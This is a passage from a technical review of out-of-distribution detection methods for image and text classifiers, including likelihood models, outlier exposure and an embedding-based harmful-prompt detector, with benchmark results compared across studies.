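| ReAct | 87.1% / 90.4% | 81.9% / 92.3% | 77.4% / 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 82.4% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 95.7% |

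No method was best on every dataset. ASH had the best scores in the table on the full ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. KNN was best on CIFAR-10 but scored below MSP on ImageNet's near-OOD images. ASH and ReAct also did much worse when Zhang and colleagues replaced the residual network with a transformer.

On the full ImageNet, ASH improved on MSP mainly for far-OOD images. It reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 14.8% to 4.3% for far-OOD images, but only from 24.0% to 21.8% for near-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues found that progress on near-OOD images had generally been slower. They suggest this is partly because earlier researchers designed and tested their methods mainly on far-OOD data.

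The two versions of ImageNet share the same OOD images, so comparing them roughly tests the theory about the number of classes. MSP did worse on both groups with 1,000 classes than with 200. However, the residual networks also differed, so the number of classes may not account for the whole gap.

The benchmark gives weaker support to the idea that near-OOD images are always harder to detect. Part of the gap between near- and far-OOD images on ImageNet comes from the grouping itself, which was based on measured difficulty. The CIFAR groups are a fairer test, and MSP's gap on CIFAR-10 was only 2.7 points.

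On CIFAR-100 the order was reversed for MSP, which reached 80.3% on near-OOD images and 77.8% on far-OOD ones. The standard deviations across three training runs were 0.1 and 0.4 points, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain the gap. The energy score also did slightly worse on the far group, at 79.8% against 80.9%. The Mahalanobis distance kept the expected order, with 58.7% near and 69.4% far, but it was the worst of the three detectors on both groups.

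Whether an input counts as far from the training data depends partly on the detector. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses only the logits, and a texture or a digit can produce confident logits if some of its features happen to match one of the hundred classes. A distance score also responds to features that have little influence on the logits. The dataset labels "near" and "far" describe how the images look to people, which is only a rough guide to either score.

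Far-OOD images often differ from the training data in style as well as content, and detectors rely partly on style. Zhang and colleagues showed this by adding corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes to the ID test set. A detector should accept these images, but the near-OOD AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 points. MSP dropped from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD images and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD images. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, lost the least but still fell from 72.9% to 66.2% on near-OOD images.

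Training on more varied versions of the ID images can improve detection. AugMix trains a classifier on blends of differently distorted copies of each photograph. Combined with ASH, it scored 82.2% on near-OOD detection, the best result on the full ImageNet, and 96.1% on far-OOD detection.

### Networks that have seen more of the world

A much larger training set might supply any useful features that a small one leaves out. Fort and colleagues took networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, trained them further on CIFAR-100, and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Their best network, which combined a vision transformer with a residual network, reached an AUROC of 96.2%, compared with the previous best of about 85%.

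| Pre-trained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with residual network | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Large residual network | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| Smaller residual network | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |

Pre-training alone was not enough to beat the earlier record, since the smaller residual network stayed below it. The large residual network classified CIFAR-100 about as accurately as the transformers but was clearly worse at detection, so accuracy does not explain the difference either. With the best networks, even plain MSP beat the earlier record.

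Fort and colleagues also tried the task themselves. They looked at images from both datasets and picked out those in CIFAR-10's ten classes, which are easier to remember than CIFAR-100's hundred. Their AUROC was 96%, about the same as the best network's, though they don't present this as the limit of human performance.

The comparison may overstate how well the networks detect unfamiliar inputs, because their pre-training data probably included the "unknown" classes. CIFAR-10 consists of common animals and vehicles, and ImageNet has many categories of both. When Zhang and colleagues looked for ImageNet classes unrelated to CIFAR, they had to discard 203 of 800 candidates. The final classifier in Fort and colleagues' experiment had no output for frogs or trucks, but the network beneath it had very likely learned to recognise them.

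Another experiment shows that labels account for some of the improvement. Fort and colleagues compared two vision transformers, one pre-trained without labels and one with them. They stopped the second network's CIFAR-100 training early so that both classified about 89% of the test images correctly. Detection using the Mahalanobis distance scored 88.8% without labels and 93.1% with them. This does not settle how much prior exposure contributed, because the network without labels had still trained on the pictures. A direct test would be to remove everything resembling CIFAR-10 from the pre-training data and repeat the experiment.

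How much this matters depends on which inputs the system will receive. If a wildlife classifier covers only ten species, and pre-training included most other animals in the area, the wider knowledge is a real advantage. But the 96% is a poor guide to how the same network would handle a disease or a machine that did not exist when the pre-training data were collected. Benchmarks on ImageNet have a similar problem, because the categories in SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21k and so are not new to a network pre-trained on that whole collection.

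### Vision-language detectors

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with the names of the classes. It can also compare the photograph with the names of things outside those classes. When Fort and colleagues gave it the CIFAR-10 class names as alternatives to those of CIFAR-100, it separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 94.8%. This method requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images will show.

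NegLabel avoids this requirement by taking thousands of words from a large dictionary, choosing those whose meanings are far from all the ID classes. If s is the similarity between an image and a text, and τ is a temperature, the score is

(sum of exp(s/τ) over ID names) / (sum of exp(s/τ) over ID names and chosen words).

An image that matches the chosen words better than the class names gets a low score. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, improved the choice of words and compared their detector, InterNeg, with earlier ones on OpenOOD's version of the full ImageNet:

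| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (class names only) | 60.1% | 84.8% | 79.0% | 68.5% |
| NegLabel | 75.2% | 94.9% | 69.5% | 23.7% |
| AdaNeg | 76.7% | 96.4% | 67.5% | 17.3% |
| InterNeg | 82.2% | 96.7% | 65.4% | 17.0% |

InterNeg has almost the same near-OOD AUROC as AugMix with ASH in OpenOOD v1.5, though the two methods use very different networks. InterNeg's far-OOD AUROC is only slightly higher. The best near-OOD AUROC in Xu and colleagues' comparison was 82.6%, from a method that requires additional training. If in-distribution is the positive class, InterNeg's FPR95 means that it accepts about two thirds of near-OOD images as in-distribution.

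The way these detectors choose words may contribute to the gap. Both NegLabel and InterNeg favour words that are far from the ID classes, which makes them less likely to pick the name of a closely related class. For example, if the ID classes include many kinds of dog, the detectors are unlikely to pick the name of another breed, even though that name would best identify a photograph of that breed.

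InterNeg uses some ID data, although Xu and colleagues describe it as requiring no training on such data. It uses 16 photographs from each ImageNet class, 16,000 in all, to help select 2,000 words. It also adapts while it runs. When it classifies a test image as OOD with high confidence, it searches for an artificial text that matches the image and adds this text to its list of alternatives. On four older OOD test sets, this step raised the average AUROC from 94.6% to 97.4%. A detector that has to score each image independently doesn't have this advantage.

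### When the unknown class is already in the data

Near-OOD benchmarks are difficult to build because their classes must resemble the training classes without overlapping them. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found that widely used OOD test sets for ImageNet contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. In some sets, more than half of the images did. When a detector correctly accepted one of these images as in-distribution, the benchmark counted an error. Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO as a cleaner replacement.

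Balachandran found a different fault in a test on scanned documents. The detector switched off parts of a network at random, recorded how the network's output features changed, and flagged documents whose changes were unusual. With memos as the near-OOD class, its AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance. The score was low because the detector correctly classified memos as familiar. The network had trained on memos, and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents.

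When Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the networks, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1%, and that of the plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 55.5% to 93.7%. With three other document types held out of training in the same way, the original detector's AUROC was between 81.8% and 89.1%. The fault came from how this test split the document collection, which is a standard one. The researchers who introduced the underlying detection method had correctly held their own OOD class out of training.

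Earlier exposure to the unknown class had opposite effects in the two experiments. Fort and colleagues' detector compared new images only with CIFAR-100, so a network already trained on automobiles could place them away from the familiar classes. Balachandran's detector treated memos as familiar, which was correct because the network had seen them before, but this lowered its score because the test counted memos as unknown.

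Balachandran checks for such leaks without retraining by fitting a simple linear classifier to labelled ID and OOD features. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly while every ordinary detector has an AUROC below 65%, the supposedly unknown class may have been in the training data. In controlled tests on image networks, this check found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. A new class can also be hard to detect without any leak. For example, ordinary detectors scored between 51% and 60% on a newsgroup about Apple hardware, but the check did not flag it because the linear classifier reached only 88.2%.

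Balachandran then applied the check to 24 standard pairings of training and OOD data. It flagged only one, with CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Balachandran attributes this to the pair's difficulty, not to a leak. The result agrees with the CLP values for the same two datasets, which classifiers also separate well once they have labelled examples of both. But the difficulty is not fixed, since Fort and colleagues' best network reached 96% on this pair without any such examples.

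## Do distance and likelihood scores detect more than softmax confidence?

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) does not reflect the overall level of the logits or features that hardly affect them. Several newer scores are designed to use this information. Another approach estimates how probable the input is under the training distribution, without using the classifier.

### Scores based on logits

The simplest alternative to MSP is the largest logit. The energy score also takes account of the others:

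S(x) = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)).

When one logit is much larger than the rest, S is almost equal to it. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give a score of 10.00, and logits of 5, 5 and 5 give 6.10. Papers often put a minus sign in front of S, but without it, a higher score means a more familiar input.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, related the two scores by taking the logarithm of MSP:

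log MSP = largest logit − S.

The log of the softmax confidence equals the largest logit minus the energy score, which is the log-sum-exp of the logits. Both terms tend to be higher for in-distribution inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. In an example from "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection", a CIFAR-10 network gave a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.00 and an image of a house number 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

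The energy score reduced the average FPR95 (with ID as the positive class) from 51.0% to 33.0% across six OOD test sets. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on the texture and house-number sets. The large improvement at one threshold is therefore weak evidence that the ranking improved overall.

Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score is higher where training data is denser, because training raises the correct class's logit and that logit dominates the sum used to compute the score. But minimizing the training loss does not guarantee that common inputs score higher than rare ones, since adding 10 to every logit for one image adds 10 to its energy score and leaves the loss unchanged.

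Logit scores have a clearer advantage over MSP when many classes look alike, because MSP can then be low even for familiar images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, trace this explanation to a 2019 study by Hendrycks et al. In that study, the largest logit beat MSP by more than 10 AUROC points in some tests with many classes, but only slightly on CIFAR-10.

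### Scores based on features

The Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features with the average features of each class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the squared distance to the nearest class:

d²(x) = the minimum over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Here h is the input's feature vector, μ_c is the mean for class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance and sums the results. The same difference therefore counts more in a feature that varies little within a class than in one that varies widely.

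The formula suits classes whose features form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. The correct class probabilities are then exactly a softmax of weighted sums of the features, which led Lee and colleagues to suggest that a softmax classifier's features might form such clouds. A softmax classifier can also separate classes with other shapes, so using one doesn't guarantee that the features fit the formula. But Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the original classifier.

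The Mahalanobis distance reached the AUROC of 99.1% given earlier, on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, with two additions; without them it reached 93.9%. The first changes each image's pixels slightly before scoring, to bring the image closer to its nearest class. The second combines distances from several layers, using weights that Lee and colleagues fitted on validation examples.

Nearest-neighbour detection (KNN) makes no assumption about the shape of a class in feature space. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes the score as the distance from the input's features to those of the k-th nearest training example. The detector must store the training features, or a sample of them.

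Other methods alter the features and then compute a standard score. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) caps each feature at a limit c. Suppose a logit is half the sum of four features. An ID image with features 5, 5, 5 and 5 and an OOD image with features 20, 0, 0 and 0 both produce a logit of 10. With c = 6, the ID image's logit stays at 10 and the OOD image's drops to 3. The cap doesn't change the score of an OOD input whose features are all below c.

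ASH instead sets most features to zero, keeping only the largest. One version, ASH-B, then gives all the remaining features the same value.

### One image, four scores

These scores can disagree about the same image. Suppose a network's last layer has three features. The first serves as the cat logit and the second as the dog logit. The third describes the background and affects neither logit. The training set has four cats, with features

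(9, 1, 4), (11, 3, 4), (9, 3, −4) and (11, 1, −4),

and four dogs, which have the first two numbers swapped. The mean for cats is (10, 2, 0), the variances within a class are 1, 1 and 16, and the features are uncorrelated.

A new image has features (8.5, 1.5, 0). Let each detector accept it if it looks no stranger than the strangest training image:

| Score | New image | Strangest training image | Decision |
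|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 99.91% | 99.75% | Accept |
| Energy | 8.50 | 9.00 | Reject |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 2.5 | 3.0 | Accept |
| Distance to nearest training image | 4.06 | 2.83 | Reject |

MSP is high because the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 7, a normal difference for this network. The energy score is low because the image's largest logit is smaller than that of any training image. The Mahalanobis distance is small because the image lies near the mean for cats. The nearest neighbour is far away, though, because half the training cats have a background value of 4 and half have −4, so none lie near that mean.

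MSP and the Mahalanobis distance give the right result if the image shows a cat against an unusual background, while the energy and nearest-neighbour scores do if it shows a fox. The eight training images aren't enough to determine which score to trust.

### New classes and new appearances

Tests of real detectors have the same ambiguity, because images of new classes often come from other collections and so also look different. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to remove the difference in appearance. They took 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. They excluded broader and narrower versions of the 1,000 classes, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream. They also excluded all living things, because the category system classifies them inconsistently, and spent 26 hours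 checking the rest by hand.

They then tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROC for some of the detectors. In the first two columns, the ID images are ordinary ImageNet photographs. OpenImage-O consists of images of new classes from another source. In the last column, the ID images are sketches of ImageNet classes, and the OOD images are photographs of new classes.

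| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 36.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |

ASH-B scored 5.5 points higher than MSP on OpenImage-O but 0.3 points lower on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors outscored MSP by as much as one point. Every score in the last column is below chance, so the detectors usually scored a sketch of a known class as further out of distribution than a photograph of an unknown one. KNN did so in about 74% of pairs, and MSP in about 54%.

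In a smaller demonstration, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an image of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Before the zoom, softmax confidence, the energy score and ReAct all ranked the image above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the zoom, the network still gave the right answer with 98% confidence, which ranked the image above 95.3% of them. The energy score ranked it above only 83.7%, and ReAct above 61.4%.

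Some of this sensitivity does not come from training. Yang and colleagues applied several detectors to five untrained networks with random weights. The detectors still rated blurred photographs as more OOD than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs as less OOD. They performed close to chance on ImageNet-OOD, as expected without training.

The small gain from using the largest logit came from ID images that the network had misclassified. The largest logit gave these images higher scores than MSP did, while the new classes ranked almost the same under both. Higher scores for misclassified images help a detector whose only task is to find new classes. When the detector also had to catch wrong answers, MSP did better, reaching 86.9% compared with 84.1% for the largest logit.

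The averages hide differences between networks. ReAct's 63.4% is low compared with its results in OpenOOD v1.5, where it beat MSP on near-OOD images with a residual network. Excluding living things also leaves out closely related species, a common source of near-OOD inputs. The comparison with sketches is still hard to dismiss, because a detector that rejects most sketches of known objects has detected a change in style.

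### How the network affects the ranking of detectors

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared a larger set of scores on two kinds of network, a small convolutional network (VGG-13) trained from scratch and a vision transformer fine-tuned after large-scale pre-training. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into broad groups, and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups by using CLIP to measure distances between images, so the grouping did not depend on which detectors did well.

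Their main measure is the share of inputs that a system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds. They ranked the scores within each test and used statistical tests to find groups of scores that were not significantly different from the best.

For detecting mistakes on ID images, scores based on the softmax probabilities were best on both networks. For OOD images the answer depended on the network:

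- On the convolutional network, energy and the largest logit were among the best on near-OOD images. As the images became more distant and the classes more numerous, scores based on class averages, neighbours or the distance to a decision boundary took over.
- On the transformer, the most consistent scores were GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, and a score that measures how well the main patterns in the training features can reconstruct an input's features.

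Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to the shape of the features. Long training can cluster each class's features tightly around their mean and align that mean with the class's weight vector, a pattern called neural collapse. The convolutional network came close to neural collapse on Tiny ImageNet, so a score based on class means used an accurate summary of each class. The fine-tuned transformer kept more of the varied structure from its pre-training, and its class means described the data less well.

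Because the two networks differed in both design and pre-training, the comparison can't show which mattered more. The type of data matters too. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark of 24 detectors on medical images. Feature-based scores beat probability-based ones in most of its tests, and methods that worked on ordinary photographs often failed on the medical images.

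### The likelihood of an input

A classifier learns the probability of each label given an image, while a generative model learns p(x), a probability density over images. Rejecting inputs with low density seems a natural way to detect OOD inputs, and it requires no labels.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested likelihood scores with Glow, a model that turns an image into random noise through reversible steps and can therefore compute the image's density exactly. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on images of house numbers, where fewer bits mean a more likely image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the model assigned the house-number images a higher likelihood by an average of about 3,300 bits per image.

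The same thing happened with a model trained on photographs of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with models trained on celebrities' faces or ImageNet and tested on house numbers. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, also showed the effect. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. The CIFAR-10 model assigned its highest likelihood to images of a single uniform colour, at 0.59 bits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

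Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. A simple example shows why less variation raises the likelihood. Suppose pixel values are normally distributed with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 3 in the training data and 1 in the OOD data. Even under the exact training density, the average log density is 0.44 higher for an OOD value than for a training value. Over 3,072 independent values, the difference adds up to 1,365, and almost every OOD image has a higher density than almost every training image.

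In this example, the all-zeros image has the highest likelihood, but the training distribution would almost never produce it because the region around it is tiny compared with the space farther out. Nearly all the training images lie in that outer region, called the *typical set*. A detector can test for typicality by rejecting inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed another repair. They assume that an image consists of a background and some meaningful content, and train a second model on copies of the training data with some values replaced at random. The changes destroy most of the content but leave the general statistics, so the second model learns mainly about backgrounds. The score is

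log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p₀ is the background model. If both models describe backgrounds equally well, that part cancels.

The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 9.5% to 93% for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and from 8.9% to 99.4% for clothing and digits. In the second test, the original likelihood had mostly measured how many pixels were black.

The improvement was smaller on a more realistic problem. Ren and colleagues trained a model on DNA fragments of 250 letters from ten known classes of bacteria and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The plain likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, and its AUROC was 62.6%. The likelihood ratio reached 75.5%, compared with 63.4% for MSP and 52.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. Unknown bacteria were easier to detect when their genes differed more from those of the known classes.

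The ratio also depends on choices that the training data do not determine. Ren and colleagues tuned the amount of random replacement on other OOD data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) object that the method needs a suitable background model for every type of training data, and works only if both models capture the background equally well.

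### Detecting unfamiliar text

A language model is a generative model because it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in turn. Perplexity, the usual measure of how improbable a text is under the model, is the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, the perplexity is 2.83, about the same as choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step.

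Perplexity has the same weakness as image likelihood, because it depends on how common the wording is as well as on meaning. A question on an unfamiliar topic can therefore have low perplexity if its phrasing is predictable. Arora, Huang and He compared perplexity with classifier confidence on 14 pairs of datasets. Perplexity was better at detecting changes of style or domain, and confidence was better at detecting new classes.

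Embedding detectors turn a whole text into a vector and measure its distance from familiar texts. The *relative* Mahalanobis distance, which Jie Ren and other researchers applied to language models in 2022, subtracts the distance to a broad background distribution, much as the likelihood ratio subtracts a background likelihood. Fine-tuning can damage such detectors. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Uppaal and colleagues that pre-trained models group texts into clean clusters by domain. Fine-tuning for a task breaks up these clusters, and OOD texts can fall into the gaps.

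Ganguly and colleagues use embeddings to detect harmful prompts without training on any. Their system, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts from three collections of instructions for AI assistants. Three embedding models turn each prompt into vectors. For each model, T3 computes four measures of how the prompt's neighbourhood overlaps with those of the safe prompts, such as whether it lies within the usual distance of a safe prompt. A standard outlier detector, fitted to these twelve numbers for safe prompts, then scores the new prompt.

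The table compares DuoGuard, a classifier built to recognise harmful content, with the version of T3 that uses a one-class support vector machine. The percentages of safe prompts are those each system wrongly flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the harmful texts.

| Source of harmful texts | T3 AUROC | Safe prompts T3 flagged | DuoGuard AUROC | Safe prompts DuoGuard flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
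| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 99.4% | 2.0% | 82.7% | 75.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 95.8% | 17.3% | 82.4% | 93.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 45.4% | 68.2% | 99.0% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 87.6% | 85.3% | 80.6% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 87.6% | 84.2% | 78.1% |

T3's best results may be due in large part to differences in style between the safe and harmful texts. The safe texts were held-out prompts from the same kinds of source as T3's training data, while OffensEval's harmful texts were tweets. A detector could do very well by telling instructions from tweets, and the test does not show whether T3 would accept a harmless tweet. T3 was only slightly better than chance on XSTest, where harmful requests have harmless counterparts in similar wording.

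On OR-Bench, however, which contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, T3 flagged 25.2% of the safe prompts, while LlamaGuard 3, another safety classifier, flagged 14.8%. T3 still had the highest AUROC of the systems compared, at 93.4%.

T3's scores also depend on which prompts it receives together, because two of its four measures use the distances between test prompts. A batch of similar tweets might therefore be easier to flag than a single harmful request among thousands of ordinary ones, and only the second case resembles normal use.

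### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fully solve these problems. A logit score measures uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, and a feature score measures whether the network's internal representation of the input is unusual. An input can come from a different distribution without producing either result, and an input from the training distribution can produce both.

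A network's features can fail to separate OOD inputs from its training classes. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly, but its training had not required features that distinguish cats from dogs. When it was given dogs as OOD inputs, their features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

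Even when the useful features exist, a detector may be unable to identify them. Li and colleagues used the OOD images themselves to choose the directions in feature space that best separated OOD from ID images in four ImageNet networks. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to those directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But no single choice of directions suited all three kinds of OOD images, since those that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and wildlife photographs.

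Logit scores can misclassify ID images as OOD and OOD images as ID. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so networks have low confidence on them even though they are ID. Logit scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were as confident on pictures of striped textures as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and detection was close to chance.

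Li and colleagues found a similar failure in text. They tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another on two other collections of sentence pairs. With logit scores, the threshold that accepted 95% of ID pairs also accepted more than 95% of the pairs from one collection, SNLI, and more than 92% from the other. SNLI is a weak test of whether the system should have answered, because it has the same task and the same three labels as the training data, and the model may have been right about many of the pairs it accepted.

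They also trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled ID and OOD features, and used its remaining error to estimate the error that no feature score could remove. For ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, this error stayed above 5% even for the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. Existing detectors did worse than the oracle at every network size, and combining feature and logit scores did not consistently improve detection.

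Calling this error "irreducible" overstates it, because a linear classifier can separate two groups only with a flat boundary. A more flexible detector might separate features that the oracle confuses. The limit also applies to only one network's features at a time. Fort and colleagues showed how much a better network can change the results on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues agree that pre-training on many classes generally helps. Li and colleagues' argument implies that these scores can't be guaranteed to detect every kind of novelty, but a score may still work well on a known kind, provided someone has tested it on that kind.

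Their objection to generative models goes deeper, because it applies even to a perfect one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID).

A generative model trained on ID data estimates only the ID density, the denominator of the likelihood ratio. In Li and colleagues' toy example, the ID data follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the OOD data follow one centred two units to the right. A detector that uses the true ID density rejects values far from zero on either side and has an AUROC of 85.5%. One that scores larger values as more likely to be OOD reaches 92.1%, the best possible result. If the OOD curve is instead two units to the left of the ID curve, the density still scores 85.5%, but the other detector falls to 7.9%. Choosing between the detectors therefore requires some information about where the OOD inputs will lie.

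## Does training on example outliers help with outliers of other kinds?

Training a network on example outliers gives the detector information about where OOD inputs may lie. It often improves detection of other kinds of outlier, sometimes by a lot. The benefit is least reliable for new classes that resemble the known ones, and it depends heavily on the choice of examples.

### How outlier exposure works

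Hendrycks and colleagues called their method outlier exposure. The network trains on labelled ID images and on a large collection of outliers at the same time. For an ID image, the loss is the usual −log p. For an outlier, the network should give all K classes the same probability, so the loss is

−(log p₁ + … + log p_K) / K.

The total loss is the average for ID images plus λ times the average for outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. After training, the detector is still a threshold on MSP.

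Suppose a CIFAR-10 network gives an apple a 97% probability of being a bird and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes. The outlier loss is then 5.14. Training lowers the logit of any class with a probability above 10% and raises the others. The loss reaches its minimum of 2.30 when every class has a probability of 10%.

If training uses equal numbers of ID images and outliers and λ is 1, the total loss is lowest when the network gives each class the probability

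q · P + (1 − q)/K.

Here P is the probability of the class if the image is ID, and q is the probability that the image is ID rather than a training outlier. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein built the same formula into their combined classifier. The training data determine q only for images like the ID examples or the chosen outliers. For an image unlike either, q depends on which features the network happened to use to tell the two groups apart.

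A common variant adds an extra output for "none of these", labels every outlier with it, and uses its probability as the OOD score. Hendrycks and colleagues found this less effective than training for equal probabilities. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, found almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the average AUROC was 96.9% for a version with an extra class and 96.7% for outlier exposure. The extra-class version also selected the most informative outliers during training, which may have helped it.

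*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) explains that such methods can perform alike because each combines an estimate of whether the input is in-distribution with an estimate of its class. The same study found that a simple classifier trained to tell in-distribution inputs from outliers is also a powerful detector if it shares its features with the main classifier.

Adding a "none of these" class can fail badly when the training outliers cover too narrow a range. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples for the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to either kind of training outlier.

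### Training on noise

Noise is a useful test case because photographs look nothing like it. Hein and colleagues trained networks on batches that were half ID images and half blurred noise. Their method, CEDA, adds the logarithm of the top probability on each noise image to the loss, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks:

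| Images | Standard | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet classes unlike those of CIFAR-10 | 75.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% |
| Noise optimised to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

CEDA learned to reject noise completely, and this also improved its detection of house numbers, raising the AUROC from 85.0% to 97.8%. It did not help with photographs of unfamiliar objects, where the AUROC for CIFAR-100 fell slightly, from 85.6% to 85.0%.

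The same noise was more useful when the known classes were simpler. For a network trained on house numbers, CEDA cut average confidence on classrooms from 72.2% to 36.4% and on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 55.1%. For a network trained on handwritten digits, it cut average confidence on pictures of clothing from 65.4% to 37.3%, but on handwritten letters only from 82.1% to 78.7%. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on images structured like the training data. A feature that distinguishes digits from noise may also distinguish digits from clothing, but letters are made of the same kinds of strokes as digits.

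CEDA also left the CIFAR-10 network overconfident on some images close to the noise it had trained on. A search among images near the noise could still raise the network's confidence to 98.5% on average. ACET, the worst-case version of CEDA, runs a similar search during training. For each noise image, it takes 40 steps towards the most confident image nearby, then trains the network to be uncertain about the result.

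Even against a stronger search of 200 steps, ACET reached an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 3.2% for CEDA. ACET also lowered average confidence on test photographs that an attack had altered to mislead the network, from 100% to 63.3%, although its training included none. The AUROC for separating these photographs from unaltered ones was still only 51.2%, about chance.

ACET was no better than standard training on CIFAR-100, classroom images and ImageNet. The ReLU theorem also still applies, because it holds for any ReLU network however it was trained. But ACET did help with scaled noise clipped to the valid pixel range. The share of these images with a confidence above 95% fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, and to 50.2% for the house-number network.

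### Real images as outliers

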